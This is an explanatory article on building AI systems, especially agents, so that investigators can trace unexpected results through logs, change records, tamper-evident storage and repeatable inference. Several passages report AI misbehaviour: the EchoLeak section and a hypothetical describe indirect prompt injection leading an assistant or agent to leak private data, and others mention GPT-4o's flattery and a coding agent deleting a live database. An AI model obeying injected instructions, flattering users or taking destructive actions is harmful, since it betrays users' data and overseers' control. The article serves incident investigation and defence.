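# Designing AI systems so that experts can trace and explain unexpected results

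## What expert investigators need that users do not

Traceability in an AI system means that someone can follow a result back through recorded steps to whatever produced it. It matters most after an unexpected result, meaning an output or action that the system's designers or users did not intend or foresee, whether or not it caused harm. Users tend to encounter such results first, but they can usually report only what they saw. An investigator, a person with machine learning expertise who may work inside or outside the company that built the system, has to find out why the result occurred. The investigator can work only with what the designers had already built the system to record, repeat and reveal.

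BAIR, the AI research laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates the problem with an invented case about a company that builds AI assistants for business customers. A healthcare client urgently reports that the assistant gave a confident but incorrect answer to a health question, with no sources and no signal of uncertainty. Suppose the question was about the highest safe dose of a painkiller. The person who asked it wants a correction and a short reason, perhaps that the assistant relied on an out-of-date leaflet. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, calls this kind of reason a "rationale explanation", meaning the reasons for a decision in terms that a layperson can follow.

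The engineer starts with the sentence about the leaflet. Until someone checks it, it is one guess among several, and the others would require different repairs.

### Where a wrong answer can come from

The assistant's central component is a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes which text is likely to come next. The models in current assistants are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights through a training procedure rather than choosing them one by one. The procedure runs the network on enormous numbers of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. If the training examples contained the wrong dose, the model may reproduce it without drawing on the leaflet at all.

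An unexpected result may be partly due to chance. A model produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible continuation, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, which engineers call sampling. Asked the same question ten times, a model can give the right drug dose nine times and the wrong one once. A user who asks again and gets a correct answer may conclude that somebody has fixed the fault. An engineer has to find out how often the wrong answer comes up, which requires asking the question many times.

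The model may also have been given bad input. It works from its context window, the full text it receives: the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any passages fetched from a retrieval store, which is a searchable collection of documents. The user typed one line of this text and may never see the rest. The scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, assembles the text, runs any tools and passes on the output. If the scaffold cuts off a leaflet halfway through its dosage table, the answer can be wrong even when the leaflet is correct and the model is working properly.

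The longer a task runs, the more places an investigator has to look for the source of an error. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser or a code runner. It might copy a wrong figure from a web page early on and give it to the user forty steps later. To find where the figure came from, the investigator needs a log, which is any record the system makes of its inputs, outputs, actions and settings. The most useful kind here is a trace, a step-by-step log of one run. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Researchers dispute how far anyone can rely on it, even though it reads like an explanation of the result.

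All these causes can look alike from outside. In a 2022 article for The Next Web, researchers on RoboTIPS, a British project on responsible robotics, gave the example of a care robot that does nothing when a person falls and calls for help. A loud fan may have drowned out the call, or the robot may have picked up the words but failed to interpret them. The family sees the same unresponsive robot either way, but the first fault needs a better microphone and the second needs a better speech model.

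### Transparency and explainability in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, a technical standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), treats users and investigators as separate audiences. It sets out "measurable, testable levels of transparency" for autonomous systems, including those that use machine learning. IEEE counts chatbots, medical diagnosis systems, care robots and self-driving vehicles as autonomous systems. According to the IEEE (2022) listing, the board approved the standard on 8 December 2021 and it was published on 4 March 2022.

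The roboticist Alan Winfield, who chaired the working group, explained the draft and its definitions with Booth and colleagues in *IEEE P7001* (2021). The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. Explainability is the degree to which a system's internal state and decision-making "are accessible to non-expert stakeholders". A system with excellent logs but nothing a layperson can understand is therefore transparent to its engineers but hardly explainable.

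*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, separates transparency for users from transparency for experts. An international specification on explainability (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets goals for developers, evaluators and auditors as well as users. A supplier who promises "explainability" may therefore mean explainability for users or for experts, and it is worth asking which.

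IEEE 7001 names five groups with a claim to transparency: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. Winfield and colleagues published shortened versions of two of these scales, worded for robots. (An actuator is a motor or any other part that moves.)

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
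|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in various circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | The manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs, with dates and times |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function, with a spoken or displayed answer | The same log in an existing open or industry format, with high-level decisions added |
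| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | No definition in the 2021 paper | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The left-hand column lists things to read and questions to ask, and the right-hand column lists records. For a chatbot, the context window is the closest equivalent to sensor inputs and user commands, and the text it returns and the tools it calls are the closest equivalent to actuator outputs.

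The two scales also work differently. User levels are alternatives, so a designer may supply the simulation instead of the manual. Investigator levels build on one another, because a log of reasons is little use to someone who cannot see the inputs behind them. A system's level on one scale cannot be inferred from its level on the other. A robot that fluently answers "why did you just do that?" may keep no records, which would put it at level 3 for its owner and level 0 for someone investigating its accident.

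Some of the wording changed after the 2021 paper. In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) worked from an August 2021 draft and reported no significant differences between it and the published standard in the parts they used. In their version, information must be "truthful" instead of "honest", and accessible information about scenarios and general principles of operation replaces the user manual. Level 5 for users now has a definition: a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context. They compared only the definitions and the user levels. The investigator levels in the table are still those of the 2021 paper, so a company that wants to certify a product should take the exact wording from the standard.

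The levels may be hard to test in practice. Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 people who design or build such systems and showed each of them one of the first three user levels with a scenario about content moderation or credit scoring. Four found the level appropriate, 11 found it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate. One software engineer objected that nobody could judge whether a system met level 1 without knowing who the users were and what they needed to know.

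IEEE 7001 has a similar gap for investigators. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) criticises the standard for leaving out event-level data structures, the exact fields each log entry must contain. If two companies both keep time-stamped logs, an investigator may still find only one company's usable. IEEE's scope statement says the standard gives no advice on how to design transparency into a system. Compliance also requires only level 1 for a single group. Winfield and colleagues themselves call a bare claim of compliance misleading, and want companies to state the level for each group.

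### The flight recorder

The investigator scale follows the example of aviation. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, date the first flight data recorders to 1958, on larger aircraft. Early recorders stored data such as the pilots' control movements, and modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters. Their popular name, "black box", is confusing here because machine learning researchers also use it for a system whose inner workings nobody can follow.

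In 2017, Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots, which they named the ethical black box. It stores what the robot sensed, did and decided. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot. Storage is finite and new records overwrite old ones, which limits how far back an investigator can look. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's recorder holds as little as 30 seconds.

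The needs of users and investigators conflict even in this device. One advertised benefit is that a robot could use its recorder to answer "why did you just do that?". But Winfield, van Maris and colleagues admit in a footnote that a robot with access to its own recorder would break the one-way rule.

Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University and an international group of co-authors wanted recorders in all kinds of autonomous systems, even robot lawnmowers. Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) reports that they looked to insurers, courts and customers to pressure companies into installing them, rather than asking for a government mandate. But having a recorder resolves less than aviation's experience might suggest. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives the example of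 simple data recorders in driverless cars, which showed investigators what went wrong but not why. The RoboTIPS researchers, writing for bidt, a Bavarian research institute, added that a recorder improves safety as part of an investigation that people accept as impartial, not by itself.

### Choosing a level

Winfield and colleagues use a fictional company, nextVac, to show how a designer would use the scales. The company makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell one to hospitals, clinics and care homes. It first visits such places to learn what they need. Then, before writing a product specification, it sets a level for each of the five groups and gives a reason.

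nextVac will give users a manual and an interactive guide (levels 1 and 2). It will not answer users' questions, because it has only a few behaviours and will signal them with lights and sounds. Investigators will get a log that includes high-level decisions and contains no personal data (level 3). They will not get the reasons for decisions or visualisation tools, on the grounds that the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

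This is a good argument for a vacuum cleaner. The machine can do little more than sweep, turn, stop and return to its charger, so an engineer who has the program and the sensor readings can usually work out why it turned. Winfield and colleagues also see value in having a company justify the levels it declines, because somebody then has to defend each omission as a decision.

The same two tests give the opposite result for the assistant that gave the wrong dose. There is no practical limit to its possible outputs, and its behaviour comes from training. By nextVac's reasoning, an investigator would therefore need level 4.

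### Why reasons are hard to log

Level 4 is straightforward for some machines. Suppose a robot is programmed to return to its charger when its battery falls below 10%. The programmer can add a line that writes "battery low" to the log whenever this rule fires, and the entry will be true because it records the condition that the program tested. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) applies the idea to robots with an ethical governor, a separate component that carries out the robot's ethical reasoning. A recorder that stored the governor's successive internal states would let an investigator discover exactly why the robot chose wrongly. Designers still have to plan for such a log because, as Winfield and colleagues point out, it requires access to the control system's internal processes, which a robot's ordinary programming interface does not normally give.

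A neural network converts the text in its context window into a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and produces probabilities for the next piece of text. No explicit rule triggers the result. An engineer can save every intermediate number, but even that complete record would have no entry for "relied on the old leaflet", because the network does not store its reasons separately. Aircraft recorders avoid this difficulty because they record quantities that investigators already understand, such as altitude. Winfield and colleagues left open whether a system counts as transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand its behaviour.

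The 2022 draft format for the ethical black box includes a field for a decision code, followed by free text for the reason. This field is optional, as is every other field for what the robot sensed or did. The programmer of a rule-based robot knows what reason to enter. For a neural network, the text can't come from the computation itself, so it has to come from the model's chain of thought or from a second program that interprets the network. Both give the investigator an interpretation, and members of the working group worried that interpretations generated by the system could introduce bias or error into the record. They also cited Kaur and colleagues (2020), who found that explanation tools led people to place too much confidence in a model.

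Recent attempts at level 4 avoid the problem by building the system from nameable parts. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes a robot framework that writes a time-stamped record in every decision cycle and measures whether each factor in a decision traces back to sensor evidence. When the chain is incomplete, another measure counts the links that the log documents. The method assumes that a decision has separate factors to list, which a neural network does not supply on its own.

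*Log-Insight* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to diagnose failures in large online services. Engineers were at first reluctant to act on its written summaries during an outage. The tool's developers had each report list the exact log patterns and percentages behind every hypothesis, which an engineer could check against the raw data in under 30 seconds. The operations team said this was the main reason they adopted the tool, and that engineers used the evidence even when they already trusted the conclusion. This feedback is qualitative, comes from one deployment, and concerns server failures, where the underlying data are easy to read. Still, it suggests that investigators should treat a logged reason from a neural network as a hypothesis, whose usefulness depends largely on whether the inputs, outputs and settings stored with it allow someone to test it.

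## What the system should record

Designers must decide what to log before they know which unexpected results they will need to explain. A sensible way to do this is to list the causes an investigator might suspect and record whatever would tell them apart. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) does this for agents. Its approach comes from accident investigation, where investigators use a standard classification from aviation to trace a crash from the pilot's mistake back to the supervision and management behind it.

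### Three kinds of cause

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training method, the scaffold and the system prompt, which contains the instructions a developer places in every context window. A single fault in one of these factors can produce a whole class of incidents. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

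Contextual factors are specific to a particular use: how the user worded the task, which tools the agent had, and what information reached it. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer support agent that looks up each customer's order history before giving advice. The service that holds the orders accepts only a limited number of requests, and when it rejects one, the agent gives generic advice. The customer may well blame the model for the poor answer.

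Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent carries out the task. It may fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action or make mistakes in carrying out a good one. For example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website could overlook existing code that does part of the job, or misunderstand what a subscription is and never write the code for recurring bills. Ezell and colleagues use these terms only to describe behaviour, and do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

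An incident can have causes of more than one kind. Suppose hidden text on a web page leads an agent to send a user's private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, and the weak filter that let the text through is a system factor. A company could block the page, improve the filter, or both. The categories are therefore most useful as a checklist of hypotheses, and it matters little if two investigators classify the same fault differently.

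### Which record tests which cause

Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep three groups of information. Activity logs cover the inputs and outputs of the agent and each of its components. System documentation and access cover how the developer built the system, what has changed since, and the means to run it again. Tool information covers what each tool could do and what happened when the agent used it. The table lists the main records and the possible causes that investigators can test with them, along with questions about the assistant that gave the wrong painkiller dose.

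| Record | Causes it can test | Question about the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | System | Did the instructions discourage the assistant from citing sources? |
| Logs of scaffold components | System | Did the scaffold cut the leaflet off halfway through the dosage table? |
| Documentation and change logs | System | Did anyone change the model or prompt shortly before the complaint? |
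| User's messages and retrieved information | Contextual | Was the leaflet out of date? |
| Tool versions, states and errors | Contextual | Did the document search fail and return nothing? |
| Chain of thought, answers and actions | All three | Did the model confuse the adult's dose with the child's? |
| Times and identifiers | All three | Which version answered, and in which session? |
| Model version, random seed and other settings | All three, mainly by allowing a replay | Does the same wrong answer come up again? |

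No record in the table is specific to cognitive errors, so an investigator often has to identify them by elimination, for instance by confirming that the model gave the wrong figure even though the right leaflet was in the context window, complete and legible. The chain of thought can be more direct evidence, but as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, it does not always match the reasoning that produced the answer.

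Information about an agent's tools is easy to overlook because the agent's log may not contain it. For example, screenshots from an agent's browser may not show that the user agreed to a website's data collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the state of a tool before, during and after its use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Some of this information exists only on the user's computer, so developers would have to ask the user for it, as ordinary software asks for permission to send a diagnostic report.

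This list rests on argument and examples. The framework does not include a trial of how often investigators with all these records find a cause that others miss, though such a trial would be useful.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that could cause Copilot's model to reveal confidential information without any action by the user. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. Researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it.

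The official public entry is very short. Microsoft states in a one-sentence description, reproduced in GCVE (2025), that "AI command injection" let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. The affected-version field contains only a dash, and the entry marks Copilot as a service that runs entirely on the provider's side.

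Together with the researchers' account, this establishes the attack's route and possible consequences, and shows that Copilot's scaffold neither caught the malicious input nor blocked the harmful output. Ezell and colleagues note that outsiders do not know how the scaffold's defences worked or what their limits were, and know little about which email texts would have succeeded. The model may also have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

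The right repair depends on whether the model can tell an email's text from its user's request. If it can't, it might need clearer markings of where each piece of text came from. If it can but follows the email's instructions anyway, better markings will achieve little, and the developer probably has to change the training.

Three kinds of records would help settle these points. Activity logs would show the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and the output. The chain of thought might show how the model interpreted the hidden commands. Documentation and change logs for the defences would show whether Microsoft's patch removed the weakness or only blocked one way of exploiting it.

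A customer could learn less from its own log. Microsoft now lists the fields in Copilot's audit records, which include an identifier for each email or file that Copilot accessed, the model's name and version, and a flag for any injection that Microsoft's detector found. A customer could use these to establish that Copilot had read a suspicious email before it answered. But the listed fields do not include the text of messages, intermediate prompts or reasoning. A negative flag can also mean either that an email was harmless or that the detector missed the attack, and EchoLeak worked because the defences missed it.

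### What disappears first

Investigators of computer crime collect evidence in order of volatility. They copy a computer's working memory before its disks because the memory will be lost first. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes an equivalent order for AI systems, with nine layers.

| Layer, most volatile first | What it contains | Can an investigator get it later? |
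|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory | Intermediate numbers on the chips that run the model | Hardly ever, and only with special preparation |
| 2. Context window | The full text given to the model | Only if the system saved or intercepted it |
| 3. Network and tool traffic | Requests and replies in transit | Only if someone was capturing it |
| 4. Host memory | The working state of the server and the agent software | In principle, but suitable tools are immature |
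| 5. Serving logs | Requests, responses and routing decisions | Yes, if logging was on |
| 6. Retrieval store | Documents and their search index | Yes, but the contents keep changing |
| 7. Agent traces and memory | Saved actions and accumulated notes | Yes, if the agent software saved them |
| 8. Model weights | The trained parameters | Yes, for whoever holds them |
| 9. Training data and lineage | The data and process behind the model | Usually only for the original developer |

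For the first three layers, collecting evidence quickly after an incident is rarely enough. By the time a user complains about the painkiller dose, the request has ended and its context window is gone, unless the system saved a copy. Serving logs won't exist either if nobody switched them on. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what to record from these layers, without a particular incident to justify the expense.

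Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that weights and training data last a long time and can often explain most about a cause, but usually remain with the company that trained the model. The business that first notices the harm may be unable to get them, which makes its own logs more important.

If a company can save only one of the volatile layers, the context window is probably the best choice. Anyone with the weights of the right model version can recompute much of what was in accelerator memory from the exact text, apart from small numerical differences, but nobody can recover a conversation that has vanished from every layer. The retrieval store needs particular care because people naturally respond to a complaint by correcting the faulty leaflet, which destroys the evidence unless the system kept the old version or the passage it gave to the model.

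The nine layers are a proposal, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested their workflow on a set of real investigations. The order also may not hold for every system, because some companies may replace a retrieval store once a year and delete agent traces every week.

### Full text or hashes

The context window is also large. Suppose an agent adds 10,000 characters to it at each of 40 steps. Saving the whole window at every step takes 8.2 million characters, or roughly 8 megabytes for one run. Saving only the additions takes 400,000 characters, about a twentieth as much, but the log must then record each time the scaffold shortened or summarised earlier text. Otherwise nobody can reconstruct the text the model was given at, say, step 30.

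Another way to save space, and to protect private text, is to store a hash, a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, and in practice any change gives a different one. Nobody can turn the hash back into the original text. With a hash of the leaflet, an investigator can confirm that a surviving copy is the one the assistant used. If no copy survives, the hash can't help the investigator find out what was wrong with the dosage table.

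Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a recorder for agents that combines the two. Its main log holds hashes and basic details such as the time and the tool's name, and a separate store holds the full content in encrypted form. Each event has its own key, so a company can let an auditor read some events without revealing the rest. If the company loses the separate store and has no copy, the hashes still prove that a log existed, but nobody can read its contents.

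Teams that accept default settings may not record prompts and responses, because standard logging conventions avoid capturing such sensitive content. OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, notes that engineers usually need this text to debug a bad answer from a language model, whereas they can usually debug a slow database query without reading the data in it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between privacy and traceability, because logs with less personal data can contain too little detail to trace a result. Full text also attracts attackers, so Google advises companies to secure agents' logs separately.

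Keeping the full text in a protected store and hashes of it in the main log is probably best for investigators. Hashes alone are enough for material that someone else reliably preserves, such as a published software package.

### How many steps to log

A log of only the user's question and the final answer leaves out the steps in between. Ezell and colleagues recommend separate logs for every component, including filters, the code that interprets the model's output, and any second model that checks the first. In their example, a coding agent fails to fix a bug because it does not see all the error messages. If the scaffold dropped some of them, the final answer would show only that the fix failed, but a log of the scaffold's inputs and outputs would show where the messages disappeared.

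*Agent Flight Recorder* divides the record of each action into eight fields: the action the model proposed, the automatic checks on it, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the documents and environment involved, the software versions, and the agent that delegated the task. In one of the cases behind the design, a coding agent deletes a company's live database. An investigator can use these fields to check whether the model proposed the deletion, which safeguard let it through, and whether a person approved it. If the proposed command differs from the one that ran, the fault probably lies in the software between them.

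By design, the recorder omits the chain of thought. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that its form varies between providers and versions, that it may expose private or proprietary information, and that a provider's contract may forbid logging it. Ezell and colleagues, however, want companies to keep the chain of thought. Google takes a middle position in its guidance on agents, asking developers to record inputs, tool calls, parameters and outputs in all cases, and intermediate reasoning where feasible.

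The difference comes largely from what each log is for. People can settle a dispute about who authorised a deletion without seeing the model's reasoning, but an investigator who wants to know why the model proposed the deletion has little other evidence, and should have the chain of thought where the contract allows it. Users need much less. OpenAI has suggested giving them a ledger of an agent's actions, so they can check what it did without approving each step.

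The company that builds an agent must build these recording points into its software. A business that only deploys the agent can configure logging and watch the results, but it can hardly log a step that the product does not expose. Buyers should therefore ask about individual components before signing a contract.

### Log formats

A log can contain the right facts and still be slow to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in artificial logs of agent activity and compared a plain text search with a search over named fields. For the relevant safeguard check, the text search returned 79 matches, one of them correct. For the relevant delegation, it returned 13, again with one correct. The field search returned only correct matches in both cases. The researchers wrote the queries themselves. They also compared their recorder with simple logging, so a mature commercial tool might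 do much better than their text search.

Named fields help most when different products use the same names. The main attempt at this is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for reporting what software does. Its conventions for generative AI cover model calls, retrieval, tool use and agent steps. They are not yet settled. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", the least mature of the project's three levels. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, which still had no official release on 21 August.

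Log fields and their names have changed repeatedly, and Greptime (2026) lists the changes by version. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's supplier from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name". Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, version 1.40 added a record type for retrieval, and version 1.41 added counts of reasoning tokens, the pieces of text in a chain of thought. An investigator who searches a year of logs using the old supplier field could miss every record made after the switch.

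Two parts of one system can use different names for the same field, because OpenTelemetry's guidance is that existing logging tools built on version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions should keep their old format by default and offer the newer one as an option. The conventions are still worth adopting, because the alternative is a private format that every outside investigator has to learn. But each trace should record which version it follows, and a company should keep the original entries when it converts old logs to a new format.

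### Change logs

The cause of an unexpected result may predate the run by weeks. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, the model became overly flattering and agreeable. The company suspected a combination of changes that had each "looked beneficial individually". Even a perfect trace of one flattering conversation could not have shown this, because the likely cause was a difference between two versions of the model.

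Ezell and colleagues want a change log for every new model version, listing the training data, feedback and learning methods behind the update and any changes to the scaffold. Sidhu and colleagues ask for a complete, timestamped record that also covers safety filters, tool access and deployment approvals. The Grok case shows why the record should include prompts too, since a developer can change a chatbot's behaviour by editing the system prompt, without releasing a new model version that others would notice.

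*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple prototype log that stores one event per line, with a time and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. An auditor can filter the log for everything that happened to one model between two dates, or for every approval of a given deployment. To connect these events to a particular answer, the trace of that answer has to include the same identifiers.

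Many companies rent their model from a provider that may update it without notice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped statement that ties a behaviour to the exact model, settings, retrieval store and serving conditions that produced it. They describe this as a missing capability. Until providers offer it, a company can record the version name that the provider reports, but cannot verify that the name still refers to the same model.

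A change log narrows the search for a cause but does not identify it. OpenAI knew what it had changed in GPT-4o but could only offer a hypothesis about how the changes had combined.

### Links between agents

When one agent passes work to another, the cause of an unexpected result can be hard to find even if each agent keeps a perfect trace. Suppose a planning agent misreads a customer's request and asks a purchasing agent to buy 100 chairs instead of 10. The purchasing agent's trace will show that it carried out the order correctly.

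*Agent Flight Recorder* links the two traces by storing, with a delegated task, the identity of the agent that delegated it, the hash of the corresponding entry in that agent's log, and the limits of the authority that agent passed on. An investigator can then trace the order for chairs back to the misreading. If the agents belong to different companies, Bindschaedler and colleagues also recommend a signed token, so that the delegating company cannot later deny having authorised the task.

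Agents often run several tool calls at once, so clock times alone may not give the right sequence. The recorder numbers events in the order it receives them and marks those that ran concurrently, so that an investigator doesn't assume event 12 caused event 13. The links between events have had little testing on real work. Bindschaedler and colleagues checked their overhead figures on five traces from a coding agent, none of which contained delegation. In systems with many agents, usually only whoever runs the coordinating software can keep the identifiers consistent.

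### Protection against tampering

A company under investigation or an intruder may have a motive to alter logs. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs in formats that make unauthorised changes detectable, and recording who has had access to them.

The usual way to make edits to a log detectable is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the value in entry 501. To hide the edit, they would have to rewrite every later entry, and even then anyone with an older copy could detect it. The last entry has no successor, so the chain alone does not protect it.

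*Agent Flight Recorder* adds a second layer to close this gap. It groups the events, for instance into batches of 100, and combines their hashes in pairs until a single hash, called the Merkle root, represents the whole batch. It then computes

R(t) = H(M(t), R(t − 1))

where H is the hash function, M(t) is the Merkle root of batch t, and R(t − 1) is the result for the previous batch. A missing batch breaks the sequence. An investigator can also verify a single event without the rest of the log, because a few intermediate hashes are enough. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which the proof for a log of 80 million events took up only 3 kilobytes.

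The final layer publishes each R(t) on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. This guards against a company that keeps two complete versions of its history and shows each to a different audience. Each version is internally consistent, so people can tell which one is false only by checking them against a value published earlier.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught every reordering but missed one of the ten edits and one of the ten deletions, both at the last entry. With batches, the system caught every edit, deletion and reordering. It needed the blockchain layer to detect duplicate histories, and with that layer it detected all ten. There were no false alarms.

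Recording events took little time or storage. Plain logging took a median of 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, and the full system took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, or about half a gigabyte for a million events. The event that closes each batch took much longer, about 30 milliseconds, though a live system could do part of that work in the background. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These figures come mainly from short artificial events, so storing full context windows would take additional space.

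Most companies probably do not need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits. If the parties can agree on an auditor in advance, a trusted timestamping service may be cheaper. A public chain is mainly useful to organisations that have no intermediary they all trust.

None of these methods can show that a log is complete. If an action bypasses the recorder, the chain remains intact but the action is missing from the log. Entries written after an intruder has taken over the machine may also be false from the start. Omissions can happen without tampering, too. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a gap, since closed, in which Copilot's audit records could leave out a file it had used. Hashes would not have exposed the gap, because nobody had altered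 an entry. A more promising check is to run tasks whose steps are known in advance, compare the log with what the agent did, and repeat this after every update to the scaffold.

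## Making a run repeatable

Even a complete log shows only what happened. To test a hypothesis about the cause, an investigator has to replay the case, which means running it again either unchanged or with one thing altered. If the assistant gives the right painkiller dose after the investigator replaces the old leaflet with the current one, that suggests that the old leaflet caused the mistake. The assistant could also have got the dose right by chance, so the investigator has to know whether it would have repeated the mistake with the old leaflet.

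Most of the variation between runs comes from sampling, the random choice of each token (a word or part of a word). Engineers can switch sampling off by setting the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness, to zero. The same prompt often still gives different answers, even though the software now always takes the most probable token and should give the same answer every time.

### Why identical requests get different answers

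*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test of the open model Qwen3-235B. Researchers gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

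Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

GPUs, the chips that run most models, do thousands of calculations at once, and some finish sooner than others. Thinking Machines found that these timing differences are not why the order of addition varies, although many engineers had assumed they were. Its researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. The programs that compute a language model's output normally add numbers in an order that does not depend on which calculations finish first.

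The order of addition changes because the server is also handling other users' requests. It processes many requests together in a batch and divides up the work in whichever way is fastest for a batch of that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When the batch contains one request, the GPU has processors to spare, so one adds a and b, another adds c and d, and the program combines the two results. When the batch contains four requests, each processor adds all four numbers for one request from left to right. The rounding can differ between the two methods. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user cannot see or control.

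These differences usually don't matter, because they change the answer only when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, as "Queens" and "New York" presumably were. Once one token changes, the texts diverge, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens but had little in common after the first difference.

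Models that write out long chains of thought have more opportunities to diverge between runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, even with random sampling switched off, one such model's accuracy varied by up to 9% and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens, depending on the batch size and on the number and type of GPUs. An investigator therefore can't conclude from a failed replay that somebody has changed the model.

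### Deterministic serving and its cost

To fix this, Thinking Machines made the calculations batch-invariant, so that the programs add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Its researchers rewrote the three kinds of operation in which the order had varied, and all 1,000 texts about Feynman came out identical. The rewritten programs were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software.

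The loss of speed can be greater when only some users need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower programs and the speed fell to 415. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%.

Both groups developed methods with less overhead. LLM-42 generates text in the ordinary way, then recomputes recent tokens in blocks of fixed size. If a token differs, the system discards it and everything after it, then continues from the last token that matched. The system recomputes tokens only for requests that require determinism, and more than half the requests needed no correction. CoRun processes each user's prompt separately, then fills the batch with dummy entries so that its size stays the same while the model generates text. This made it 15% to 324% faster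 than batch-invariant serving.

Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, offer deterministic modes. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these modes gave exactly the same next-token scores under different conditions. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every test. With Gemma 3 4B, both programs' modes failed some comparisons in every test. When long prompts were split into pieces of different sizes, vLLM's scores matched in none of the 90 pairs. A small difference in scores does not necessarily change the text, but a company should test a deterministic mode with its own model before relying on it.

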